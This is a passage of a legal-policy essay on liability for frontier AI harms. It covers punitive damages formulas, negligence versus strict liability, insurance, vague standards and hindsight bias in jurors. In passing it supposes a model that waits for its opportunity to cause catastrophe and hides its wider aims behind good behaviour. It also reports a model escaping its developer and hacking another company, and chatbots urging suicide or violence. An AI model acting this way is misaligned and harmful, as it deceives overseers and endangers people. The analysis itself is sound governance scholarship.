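S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is their cost multiplied by their probability when the company made its decision. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected its system to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce the risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of the same measure across all the compensable harms.

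Suppose that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and that releasing the model created a 1 in 10,000 chance of it. N is then $1 billion. Suppose also that there was a 1 in 100 chance of a related smaller accident that would injure people to the value of $50 million, and that this was the only compensable harm in prospect. CT is $500,000 (0.01 × $50 million). If the accident happens, the victims' combined compensation is 100 times CT. With EP equal to EA, the punitive damages come to

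$1 billion × 100 = $100 billion

Before release, the company faced a 1 in 100 chance of paying $100 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. That equals the uncompensable risk it was imposing on everyone else, as Weil intends.

If the chance of catastrophe were instead 1 in a million, N would fall to $10 million and the award to $1 billion. The damages would differ by a factor of 100 for the same model, accident and victims, because the experts' estimates of that chance differ by as much.

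The award therefore still depends on the contested probability, and it is more sensitive to errors in that probability than a negligence verdict is. Under the Hand formula, experts who disagree by a factor of 100 may still support the same verdict. Weil's formula uses the probability as a multiplier, so an error that doubles the probability also doubles the award.

The formula also depends on how courts read CT. Weil defines it as the harm a company should have expected, but later writes that a court need only estimate the compensable harm the system actually did. On that second reading, CP and CT are both $50 million in the example, and the award is $1 billion instead of $100 billion. The company's expected punitive damages before release would then be $10 million, a hundredth of the risk it created. Only the first reading achieves Weil's purpose, and it requires courts to estimate the probability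 of the smaller accident as well.

To estimate N, Weil would have technical evaluators list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it and the probability that it would do it if it could. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum figure, since there may be dangers that nobody thought of. Tests are fairly good at revealing whether a model can do something dangerous, but much worse at showing whether it will do so one time in 10,000 or one in a million. Weil accepts that there may be no uniquely correct figure and would let jurors choose one within the range that a reasonable person could have reached. If respected experts' estimates differed by a factor of 100, awards of $1 billion and $100 billion could both be within that range.

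Weil told Filan that juries do not need to be accurate, as long as their errors are not systematically in one direction, because what matters is the amount that companies expect to pay. This reasoning works only if companies can pay any award. Suppose that half of all juries would award $100 billion and half $1 billion, an average of $50.5 billion, and that the developer is worth $20 billion. It can pay no more than $20 billion of the larger award, so its average payment is $10.5 billion, and the overestimates no longer make up for the underestimates. The shortfall is worst for the most dangerous models, because they lead to the largest awards.

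The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula instead, which would leave judges and juries less discretion. Damages would depend on how many danger signs from a checklist the accident displays. Weil considers this formula arbitrary because it gives every sign equal weight and many of the signs are matters of degree, but thinks a legislature could enact a better one. Legislators would then have to decide how much weight each sign deserves, a judgment that reasonable-care liability was meant to leave to the courts.

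### Legal limits and missing warnings

Courts would probably strike down an award of $100 billion under present law. They generally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how large the damages can be relative to the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The $100 billion award in the example is 2,000 times the compensation, and even the $1 billion award, based on the sceptical estimate, is 20 times the compensation.

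Weil replies that punitive damages exist mainly to correct for cases in which compensation alone deters too little, which can happen without malice or recklessness. He does not expect the courts to agree. The economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and courts did not follow it. Weil therefore looks to legislation. A state could abolish the recklessness requirement for AI, and a clear statute would give companies notice of what they might have to pay, which could meet part of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness. The Court has given some support to counting harm that did not happen. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that case involved a fraud on one company with a potential loss in the millions, which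 is very different from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

The proposal also works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Weil estimates that punitive damages can deal with harms 1,000 times as large as anyone can insure if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten. The example above has 100 near misses for each catastrophe. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so at that ratio the scheme would cover catastrophes of up to $1 trillion, a tenth of the size of the one in the example.

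Weil adds that the accidents don't have to happen, because companies will take care if they expect to be punished for them. But a system capable enough to wait for its opportunity might not produce any small failures. If near misses are unlikely, Weil would consider a backstop such as government approval of models before release, as with new drugs.

A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training its clinical-trial system never to lie to patients while leaving the system's wider aims unchanged. Weil worries about this failure mode, which the formula is supposed to prevent. If the company makes the smaller accident ten times rarer without reducing the larger risk, CT falls to a tenth of its earlier value and the award rises to $1 trillion, so the expected bill is still $1 billion.

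A limit on what the company can pay defeats this protection. Suppose the company is worth $200 billion. Before it suppresses the small accidents, it has a 1 in 100 chance of owing $100 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. Afterwards it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $200 million. Its expected cost falls by four-fifths, but the risk of catastrophe is unchanged. Giving less weight to injuries only loosely connected to the larger danger does not remove this incentive, because the company also gains by making the closely connected accidents rarer.

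### Who pays for misuse, and who gets the benefit

Ramakrishnan's 2026 defence of negligence begins with the benefits of AI that developers cannot charge for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. The model caused the theft in the sense that the theft would not have happened without it. But hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for the theft, any more than they would want a programming teacher to pay if a student did the same.

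Strict liability can also discourage developers from letting models give answers that do more good than harm. Suppose that letting a model discuss medicine doses in detail earns its developer $10 million a year, brings other people $100 million in better health, and causes $40 million of harm from overdoses, for a net gain to society of $70 million. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million a year by allowing the answers, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court could count the benefits to everyone and find that answering was reasonable.

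Weil replies that governments should subsidise the forms of AI development that benefit outsiders, and that customers who value a product will pay more for it. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change the developer's mind about the medicine questions, since it would receive the money either way. Only a subsidy for those particular answers would, and no agency could manage thousands of such subsidies. This argument is strong against strict liability for everything a model contributes to, but weaker against Weil's version, which covers only abnormally dangerous systems and so would not cover the programming tutor. Even among those systems, Ramakrishnan points out, a model that helps some attackers break into computers may help more defenders protect them.

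This advantage of negligence adds to the courts' work, because a jury would have to weigh disputed benefits as well as disputed risks to decide whether a release was reasonable. Ramakrishnan thinks judges can keep this manageable by dismissing whole categories of claims early, as they did with claims against car dealers.

Negligence covers more of the harms a developer can cause than product liability, which requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. If an employee stole a model through lax security and used it to kill people, product liability would not help the victims. Negligence might, since the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that the holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Product liability also does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and it probably does not cover one that a developer publishes for free without a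 commercial motive. According to Ramakrishnan, an internally deployed model has already escaped from a frontier developer and hacked into another company. Weil makes the same criticism of product liability, but his own proposal would avoid much of the gap because it attaches strict liability to training and deploying a dangerous system, whether or not anyone buys it.

The two scholars also disagree about how hard it is to prove causation in a negligence case. If the company skipped a safety test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have led the company to fix the model or hold it back. Weil thinks this will often be impossible because AI systems are so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and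 such an accident follows, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

Ramakrishnan expects evidence of fault to matter even under strict liability. When it is unclear whether a criminal's attack depended on a particular model, judges are more willing to let a case proceed if the developer behaved badly. Strict liability might therefore make care part of the argument about causation, where it would be discussed less openly in front of jurors.

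### When misconduct is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan accepts that proving a lack of care can be too expensive for some victims. If a chatbot urges a teenager to commit suicide, the family should not need a team of machine learning experts to get their case to a jury. He proposes that a clear malfunction like this should be enough by itself to let the jury decide the question of breach, and that the jury could find for the family without further evidence of carelessness. Under a stronger version, the jury would have to find a breach unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care.

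The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine that lets jurors infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could recognise a malfunction in an AI model by asking whether the behaviour would have been a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a delusional user to attack a relative would meet this test. If a lawyer asks for information about suicide and explains that it is for a research project, providing it would not count as a malfunction, even if the lawyer later used it.

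In these cases, the proposal removes much of the difficulty this dispute creates, because jurors can look at what the model did instead of choosing between forecasts. The proposal also keeps some of the advantage that negligence law has over strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the company.

The inference is sound only if careful developers seldom release models that behave like this, which may not be true of systems with enormous numbers of users. A chatbot that holds a billion conversations a week and goes badly wrong in one out of every 100 million will do so ten times a week, and its developer may still have tested it as well as anyone could. Jurors who see only the ten transcripts may find this hard to believe. If they nearly always infer carelessness, the rule will be strict liability in practice. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that his proposal moves in that direction, but thinks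 the behaviour is shocking enough to be good evidence of fault.

The inference would help less with misuse. If a model answers a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions and a terrorist combines the answers, the model has not obviously malfunctioned. The court would again have to decide what the developer should have foreseen and how much it should have spent on prevention.

### Can anyone price the risk?

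Filan suggested to Weil that liability would have little effect on a company whose leaders thought catastrophic risk was imaginary. Weil replied that if insurance were compulsory, those leaders would still have to convince an insurer, who would avoid policies likely to cost more than they brought in. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and base the required cover on that estimate. The developer could release the model if it found a policy it could afford.

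An insurer would then have to estimate the disputed probability before the release, with its own money at stake. But because experts disagree about the risk, insurers' prices could differ widely. For $10 billion of cover against a single large disaster, an insurer that put the yearly chance at 1% would have to charge at least $100 million, while one that put it at 0.01% could charge $1 million. The developer would buy from the second, so the winner's curse would affect insurers as well as developers.

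Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers do enough to counteract this effect, for example by inspecting their customers, setting safety conditions, charging risky firms more and funding safety research. He lists underpricing to gain market share among the known failures of insurers as private regulators. He sees considerable potential for insurers to reduce harm in frontier AI, where companies are racing for market share and founders tend to be overconfident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

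Trout does not expect the market to realise this potential unaided. Mandatory cover that was broad but shallow would mostly insure against routine accidents, which companies already have good reasons to prevent. He would instead require cover for the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude, provided by a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would also bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. A monopoly has no competitor to undercut it, and developers who owned a mutual would have reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. Trout finds that this arrangement works best with liability that does not depend on fault. One likely reason is that the insurer then has to predict accidents but not how juries will judge the developer's precautions.

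No private insurer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. In an earlier proposal, from 2024, Trout suggested that the state act as insurer of last resort. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for the risks that nobody else could cover, which it would set by surveying experts, including the developers' own, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. For the catastrophe in the example above, the fee would be $1 billion if the chance was 1 in 10,000 and $10 million if it was 1 in a million. A big developer could pay even the larger fee, whereas it might never pay a punitive award of $100 billion. But the government would have to choose a probability before any harm occurred, so the proposal would no longer defer the judgment about risk.

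Ordinary insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. One reason is that thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single fault could cause moderate losses for all of them at once, which insurers would find harder to absorb than a large loss from one customer.

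These exclusions are weak evidence about frontier developers. They mainly affect businesses that use AI, insurers can choose whether to apply them, and they cover everyday problems such as defamation as well as disasters. An insurer may also exclude a risk because it has too little data to price it, even if it doesn't think the danger is especially great. But if insurance were compulsory and no insurer would sell the required cover at a price a developer could afford, the requirement would amount to a ban on the model. To avoid a ban, the regulator would have to lower the required cover and decide how much of the risk the public should bear.

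## Unclear standards: theory of over-caution, under-caution and silence about risk

Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer setting its safety budget has to guess what juries will think of its precautions, and so does its insurer. Opponents of SB 1047 called the standard vague, a word that covers several complaints. A developer cannot tell in advance how much testing or security a court will consider enough. An attorney general could sue one company over conduct that others get away with. And frontier developers have little settled practice to copy, unlike surgeons, who can do what careful surgeons have done for decades.

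### When a law is too vague to enforce

An American court can strike down a law so unclear that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or officials can enforce it as they please. "Reasonable care" usually passes this test because generations of judges have given the phrase a meaning, and because courts accept more uncertainty in civil laws about business than in criminal laws or restrictions on speech. Even a criminal law can depend on a question of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld the criminal provisions of antitrust law, although a trader's guilt could depend on whether a jury later thought a restraint of trade had gone too far.

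Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", for example by software that screens job applicants. The AI company xAI recently sued, arguing that the act denied developers fair notice because it failed to define "reasonable care" and other essential terms, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, and xAI claimed that the act's vagueness "invites arbitrary enforcement", as quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*.

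No court seems to have decided whether Colorado's duty of reasonable care was constitutional. HR Dive (2026) reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement in April 2026 at the parties' joint request. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says takes effect in January 2027 and covers only automated tools used for consequential decisions. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care. Holland & Knight (2026) counts that duty among the old act's most burdensome requirements, while *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, lists it among the important protections that Colorado gave up. The repeal is evidence that the duty was unpopular, but it is weak evidence on whether the duty was constitutional.

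xAI also made a vagueness argument against a Californian disclosure law, which sets no standard of care. In March 2026 a federal court found the record too thin to conclude that this challenge was likely to succeed, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

A law can satisfy the Constitution and still give a company too little guidance to plan by. Economists have analysed this problem in some detail.

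### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule because the authorities decide in advance how fast is too fast, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard because a court decides afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. A rule costs more to create, since somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand. A standard costs more to use, since everyone subject to it has to work out what it means for their own decision, and a court has to do the work again if the decision leads to a trial.

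This comparison favours standards for events that are rare and differ from one another. Legislators would waste their effort if they worked out the right precautions for a thousand kinds of accident and only two ever happened. AI catastrophes seem to be rare and varied in this way.

Releases of new models fit it less well. A developer has to interpret the standard at every release, whether or not any harm follows. Suppose a detailed rule on testing models for cyberattack skills would cost $30 million to research and draft, and would save developers $900,000 per release in fees to lawyers and experts. With ten releases a year, the rule would pay for itself in a little over three years, even if no case went to court. But if new training methods made the rule obsolete after two years, it would have saved only $18 million, and the standard would have been cheaper. The case for a standard in frontier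 AI therefore depends more on how fast the technology changes than on how rare disasters are.

Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A large developer can afford legal advice, but a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model may guess what the law requires or not try to find out.

Kaplow emphasises that choosing between a rule and a standard is separate from choosing between a simple law and a detailed one. SB 1047's coverage threshold was crude because legislators relied on computing power and cost alone. They could have written a more discriminating rule in advance, with more work. A fair comparison would set a detailed rule against a detailed standard, but critics of regulation often compare a rigid rule with a judge who weighs the details of each case.

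Court decisions can gradually make a standard more like a rule. Once a court has held that a particular test environment was too insecure, every developer knows not to use one like it. The process is slow if most cases settle, and by then developers may be using different test environments.

### Too much care or too little

Calfee and Craswell (1985) found in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that a profit-seeking firm may take too much care or too little when it knows only roughly how much care a court will require. Suppose a developer can take low, due or extra care against some danger, with the following results in millions of dollars.

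| | Low care | Due care | Extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Expected harm | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Total cost to society | 30 | 22 | 26 |
| Developer's total if courts certainly require due care | 30 | 10 | 16 |
| Developer's total if its chances of liability are 90%, 60% and 10% | 27 | 17.2 | 17 |
| Developer's total if its chances of liability are 40%, 35% and 30% | 12 | 14.2 | 19 |

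Due care is best for society, and a developer would provide it if it knew that courts required exactly that much. Now suppose the developer is unsure what courts require. If harm occurs, it expects a jury to hold it liable 90% of the time after low care, 60% after due care and 10% after extra care. It will choose extra care, because spending another $6 million lowers its expected liability by $6.2 million, from $7.2 million to $1 million. The extra care prevents only $2 million of harm, so most of the added spending serves to avoid liability.

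In the last row, juries are so unpredictable that care hardly affects their verdicts. Due care costs $10 million and reduces the developer's expected liability by only $7.8 million, so the developer takes low care. The same vague standard can therefore produce over-caution or neglect, depending on how sharply the chance of liability falls as the developer becomes more careful.

Calfee and Craswell express this in a formula. Let *x* be the amount of risk a firm takes, L(*x*) the expected harm and F(*x*) the chance that a court will hold the firm liable. At *x\**, the level of risk that is best for society, a firm that takes slightly more risk gains, per unit of added risk,

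[1 − F(*x\**)] × L′(*x\**) − F′(*x\**) × L(*x\**)

L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first term is the added harm the firm does not expect to pay for, because a court may excuse it. The second is the cost of a greater chance of having to pay for all the harm. The firm takes too much risk if the first term is larger, and too little if the second is larger.

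If juries nearly agree about what is reasonable, a small increase in care greatly reduces a firm's chance of being found liable, so firms tend to take too much. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a survey of this research, concludes that firms usually take too much care unless the views of judges and juries vary a great deal. Those views may well vary that much on frontier AI, because experts disagree so widely. Software is a possible precedent, since the vagueness of the standard there seems to have protected defendants. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers because it is hard to say what standard of care applies.

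Calfee and Craswell show that firms may take too much care even if juries are as likely to demand too little as too much, so jury errors do not simply cancel out. Weil argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased. This holds for the size of an award under strict liability, if the company can pay, but not for negligence, where a small difference in care can decide whether the company pays full damages or nothing.

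Some precautions are all or nothing, such as whether to hire an outside evaluator. Schwartz describes a second group of models for these choices, in which courts' mistakes in either direction make firms less willing to comply. If a developer expects a 70% chance of being held liable without an evaluator and a 30% chance with one, hiring the evaluator lowers that chance by only 40 percentage points, rather than the 100 points it would if courts made no mistakes.

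The legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan dispute the over-caution result because it assumes that a careless firm pays for all the harm that follows, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Kahan's example, which Schwartz retells, is a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose a ten-foot fence is sensible but courts wrongly require eleven feet. If the owner builds ten feet and a ball flies over at twenty, the missing foot made no difference, so the owner should not have to pay. The owner is liable only for injuries from balls that cross between ten and eleven feet. The extra foot costs more than those injuries, so the owner will build the ten-foot fence and pay for them.

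On this view, the developer in the fifth row of the table would take due care. Extra care would still cost $6 million more, but it would save only $1.2 million of expected liability (60% of the $2 million of harm it prevents). The developer in the last row would still take low care, so under this approach uncertainty can lead to too little care but not too much.

Schwartz suspects that courts limit damages in this way when they can tell which injuries the missing precaution would have prevented, and otherwise ignore the problem. AI cases could be of either kind. If a criminal used an account that a standard identity check would have blocked, the check would clearly have made a difference. But if more testing would have halved the chance of a disaster, nobody can tell whether it would have prevented the one that happened. A court that let a jury infer causation, as in *Zuchowicz*, would probably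 make the developer pay for all the harm, and developers might again be over-cautious.

Legislators could try to correct the incentives by adjusting damages. In the last row, doubling damages would persuade the developer to take due care. In the fifth row, doubling them would make over-caution even more attractive, and cutting them by about a tenth would be the right correction. A legislature would therefore have to know which pattern it faced. Schwartz found almost no evidence on how often courts make such errors or how firms respond to them, which greatly limits the theory's practical use.

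State officials with small budgets tend to pursue the worst violations, which are easier to prove and may bring larger penalties. That makes enforcement less arbitrary than xAI feared, since a company with about average precautions has little reason to expect a suit. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), which presents research by Baker and Raskolnikov, notes that firms pay more the further they fall short of the standard and get no reward for exceeding it. Uncertainty about the standard therefore raises a firm's expected penalties even when officials are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

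### Custom, guidance and the *T.J. Hooper*

A developer has some guidance on what a court might consider reasonable. It can read the safety frameworks its competitors publish, which SB 53 now makes compulsory for the largest companies in California. It can also follow the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Kierans and colleagues argue that this framework may already carry weight in negligence cases, because courts look to standards when they decide what was reasonable. A developer that ignored the framework would have to explain why if sued.

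NIST's framework describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks, but leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could therefore follow every step and still release a model that a jury considered too dangerous.

Ball suggests going further by giving developers a safe harbour if they meet best practices set by the industry or a standards body. A start-up with a better idea could depart from those practices and rely on its insurance. Developers would know which precautions were enough, but Ball worries that courts would gradually weaken the protection, as he thinks they have done with other limits on liability.

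Without such a statute, following industry custom is good evidence of care but does not prove it. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugboat ruling mentioned earlier. Two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led a prudent captain to seek port. The owners pointed out that most tugs had no receivers. Learned Hand, who wrote the Hand formula fifteen years later, replied that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt "new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what is required.

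This principle lets a jury find a whole industry careless, but the facts of the case made it unusually easy to apply. A receiver was cheap, reliable and obviously useful, and some tug owners had already installed one, so Hand could say that those owners were right and the rest were too slack. A plaintiff could use the same reasoning against an AI developer that left out a cheap safeguard that a competitor had adopted. The plaintiff would find it much harder to persuade a jury that the industry should have invented a new safeguard.

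If courts compare developers with one another, as SB 1047 would have had them do, developers may therefore benefit from sharing a low standard. They could all cut their testing without conspiring, since each could see from the others' release dates and published reports that cutting back was legally safe. However, one careful company is enough to prevent this, because plaintiffs can compare the other companies' conduct with its own.

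Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could build on that effect. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would face extra penalties or damages, and its directors could be personally liable, if it had left out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the catastrophe. The most careful company would then set the standard for each precaution. A company that invented a good safeguard would also have a commercial reason to publicise it, since its rivals would have to adopt it or risk the extra liability. The rule could lead to over-caution, however. If five companies each adopted a different expensive safeguard, a nervous board might pay for all five even if any two would be enough.

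### When it pays not to know

All this assumes that developers look for dangers and record what they find. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from doing so. If a company tests a model and discovers a danger, it creates evidence that the model could cause the injury and that the company knew it, which can lead to punitive damages. The company can avoid having such evidence to hand over by not running the test. The risk of bad publicity already gives companies a reason not to test, and lawsuits add another.

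Makers of other dangerous products have this problem too, but regulators can order them to test a chemical or recall a car. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, and SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to developers. He also thinks ignorance is more dangerous in AI than in most industries, because outsiders depend on AI companies to investigate risks that nobody yet understands well, such as models escaping human control.

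The main argument for leaving risk judgments to the courts is that a court can see what the company knew. That argument is weaker if the threat of a trial discourages the company from investigating risks, because the court will then have less evidence to examine.

The effect differs between negligence and strict liability. Suppose a cyberattack did $200 million of damage, and a developer suspects the attackers used its model. Without an internal investigation, the victims have a 10% chance of proving this. If the developer investigates, the victims can demand the findings, and their chance rises to 80%. Under strict liability, the investigation raises the developer's expected liability from $20 million to $160 million.

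Under negligence, the victims must also prove a lack of care. If they have a 50% chance of doing so, the investigation raises the expected bill from $10 million to only $80 million. The findings may also change that chance. If the findings show that the company tested the model thoroughly, and the chance of a jury finding it careless falls to 10%, the expected bill is $16 million. If they show that managers ignored warnings from their engineers, and the chance rises to 90%, the expected bill is $144 million.

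So strict liability makes evidence about causation more damaging to a company, while negligence makes evidence about its own faults more damaging. Ramakrishnan acknowledges both effects. Switching to strict liability would not remove the second effect, because proof of misconduct would still expose the company to punitive damages and might lead jurors to award more for pain and suffering.

In Ramakrishnan's example of open release, the need to prove causation can encourage a more dangerous choice. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers may have logs showing that a criminal used it. If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, there may be no logs, and the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. Under strict liability, nothing in the law offsets this advantage of publishing, but under negligence a jury might find the decision to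 publish careless in itself, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

Negligence also brings out information that would stay hidden under strict liability, because plaintiffs have to investigate the company's testing, internal arguments and rejected safeguards to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan cites research on the car industry, where such investigations led to recalls, and studies suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. Lawsuits may therefore reveal much of what a company already knows, but also discourage it from learning more.

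Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about record-keeping. They cite a study of nuclear security in which researchers consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and found that thorough governance records can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because a record helps a company that finds a danger and deals with it, provided that jurors give it credit for doing so, but hurts one that releases the model anyway. A company is therefore most tempted not to look for dangers when it expects to find them and does not want to act on them.

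Regulation does not automatically solve this. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance with the rules hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Inspectors can more easily check whether a company completed its tests than whether it was curious about the results.

### Duties to test, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

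A legislature could require testing, as SB 1047 would have done. Even without a statute, a plaintiff can argue that a reasonable developer would have run a test, so ignorance is not a safe defence. But if nobody ran the test, it may be impossible to prove what it would have revealed. A duty to test works best for dangers that somebody has already listed. It does little to make a company follow up an odd result that no rule mentions.

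Ramakrishnan proposes that developers pay extra damages if they harm someone and either failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or employed no credible independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had hired no such investigators could be personally liable. These penalties apply only if a victim wins in court, and silence makes that less likely. In the cyberattack example, the silent company had a 10% chance of paying under strict liability and the investigating company an 80% chance. A court would have to multiply the silent company's damages by eight for its expected payment to match the investigating company's. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such reform would be enough without regulation before harm occurs.

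Legislators could instead prevent safety tests from being used as evidence against the developer. American courts already refuse to treat a repair after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. A similar privilege would make testing less risky for developers, but it would also deprive victims of the best evidence of what the developer knew, and so weaken the main argument for judging care after harm.

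SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for addressing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. This makes it harder for a company to hide what its staff have found, but it cannot reveal risks that nobody investigated. It may even give a cynical manager another reason not to commission the research, since more people could disclose the results.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies address the problem more directly, because they can look for dangers that managers would rather not find. Some laboratories have had such evaluators since October 2026.

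The presence of outside evaluators counts against the simplest version of Ramakrishnan's argument, because a company that cared only about avoiding evidence would not let them look for it. But as long as access is voluntary, evaluators have a reason not to upset the company that grants it, and a developer that expects bad findings can avoid them by not inviting any evaluators.

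## Experiments on how jurors and judges assess risk after the fact

Jurors who read a developer's safety records will already know that something went wrong. Legally, they must judge the company by what it could have known beforehand, but when psychologists tested this with short simulated cases, people mostly could not do it. Researchers disagree about how much knowing the outcome would affect judgments in a real trial, and about how much of that effect is a mistake.

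### The drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran the experiment closest to an ordinary reasonable-care case, with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris might jam under the bridge and flood the land upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

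One group acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. Another group acted as jurors and learned that the city had decided against hiring one and that a flood had damaged a bakery in the bridge's first winter. Both groups heard nearly the same testimony from six witnesses, who disagreed. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years. The judge instructed the jurors to estimate the probability from the information available when the city made its decision.

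Only 24% of the planners (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, but 57.7% of the jurors (15 of 26) held the city liable for not hiring one. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have turned out differently. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine that the flood had never happened. In this group, 56% (14 of 25) still held the city liable.

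The gap between planners and jurors is too large to attribute to chance. The result for the warning is less conclusive because, with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge several other limits. To keep the groups comparable, they did not tell the students acting as jurors that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. That instruction might have led jurors to find for the city in some close cases. A trial also encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. The students also decided alone, but this matters less than it seems to, because most lawsuits are settled by lawyers and mediators who form their own views of the evidence. Strohmaier and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 when they asked people to judge the liability of company directors.

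Three-quarters of the planners approved the city's choice in advance, but a majority of the jurors called the same choice negligent. That result is worrying for a company deciding how much to spend on safety, whichever group estimated the risk better. The experiment does not show which did, and Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the planners may have been too complacent about a flood that had not yet happened.

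### The railway experiment

Punitive damages usually require recklessness, so hindsight might matter less in deciding them. In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) showed jury-eligible people a videotaped summary of a railway case. A federal safety board had ordered the company to stop running trains over a hazardous section of track. A third of the participants decided whether the order should stand. The others learned that the trains had legally kept running and that one had derailed and polluted a river. They decided whether the company should pay punitive damages. Half of all participants answered as jurors, and half gave their personal opinion as citizens.

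*What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) compared these answers with those of 95 state judges who considered the same case before attending a course on law and economics. The table uses a breakdown that Hastie gave to Lempert, a critic of the research, and that appears in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (Lempert, 1999).

| Participants | Against the railway, before the accident | Against the railway, after it | Estimated chance of a serious accident, before | Estimated chance, after |
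|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people answering as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Lay people answering as citizens | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| State judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

Hastie and Viscusi combined the first two rows and reported that anti-railway verdicts doubled, from 33% to 67%. The increase was much smaller among people who answered as jurors.

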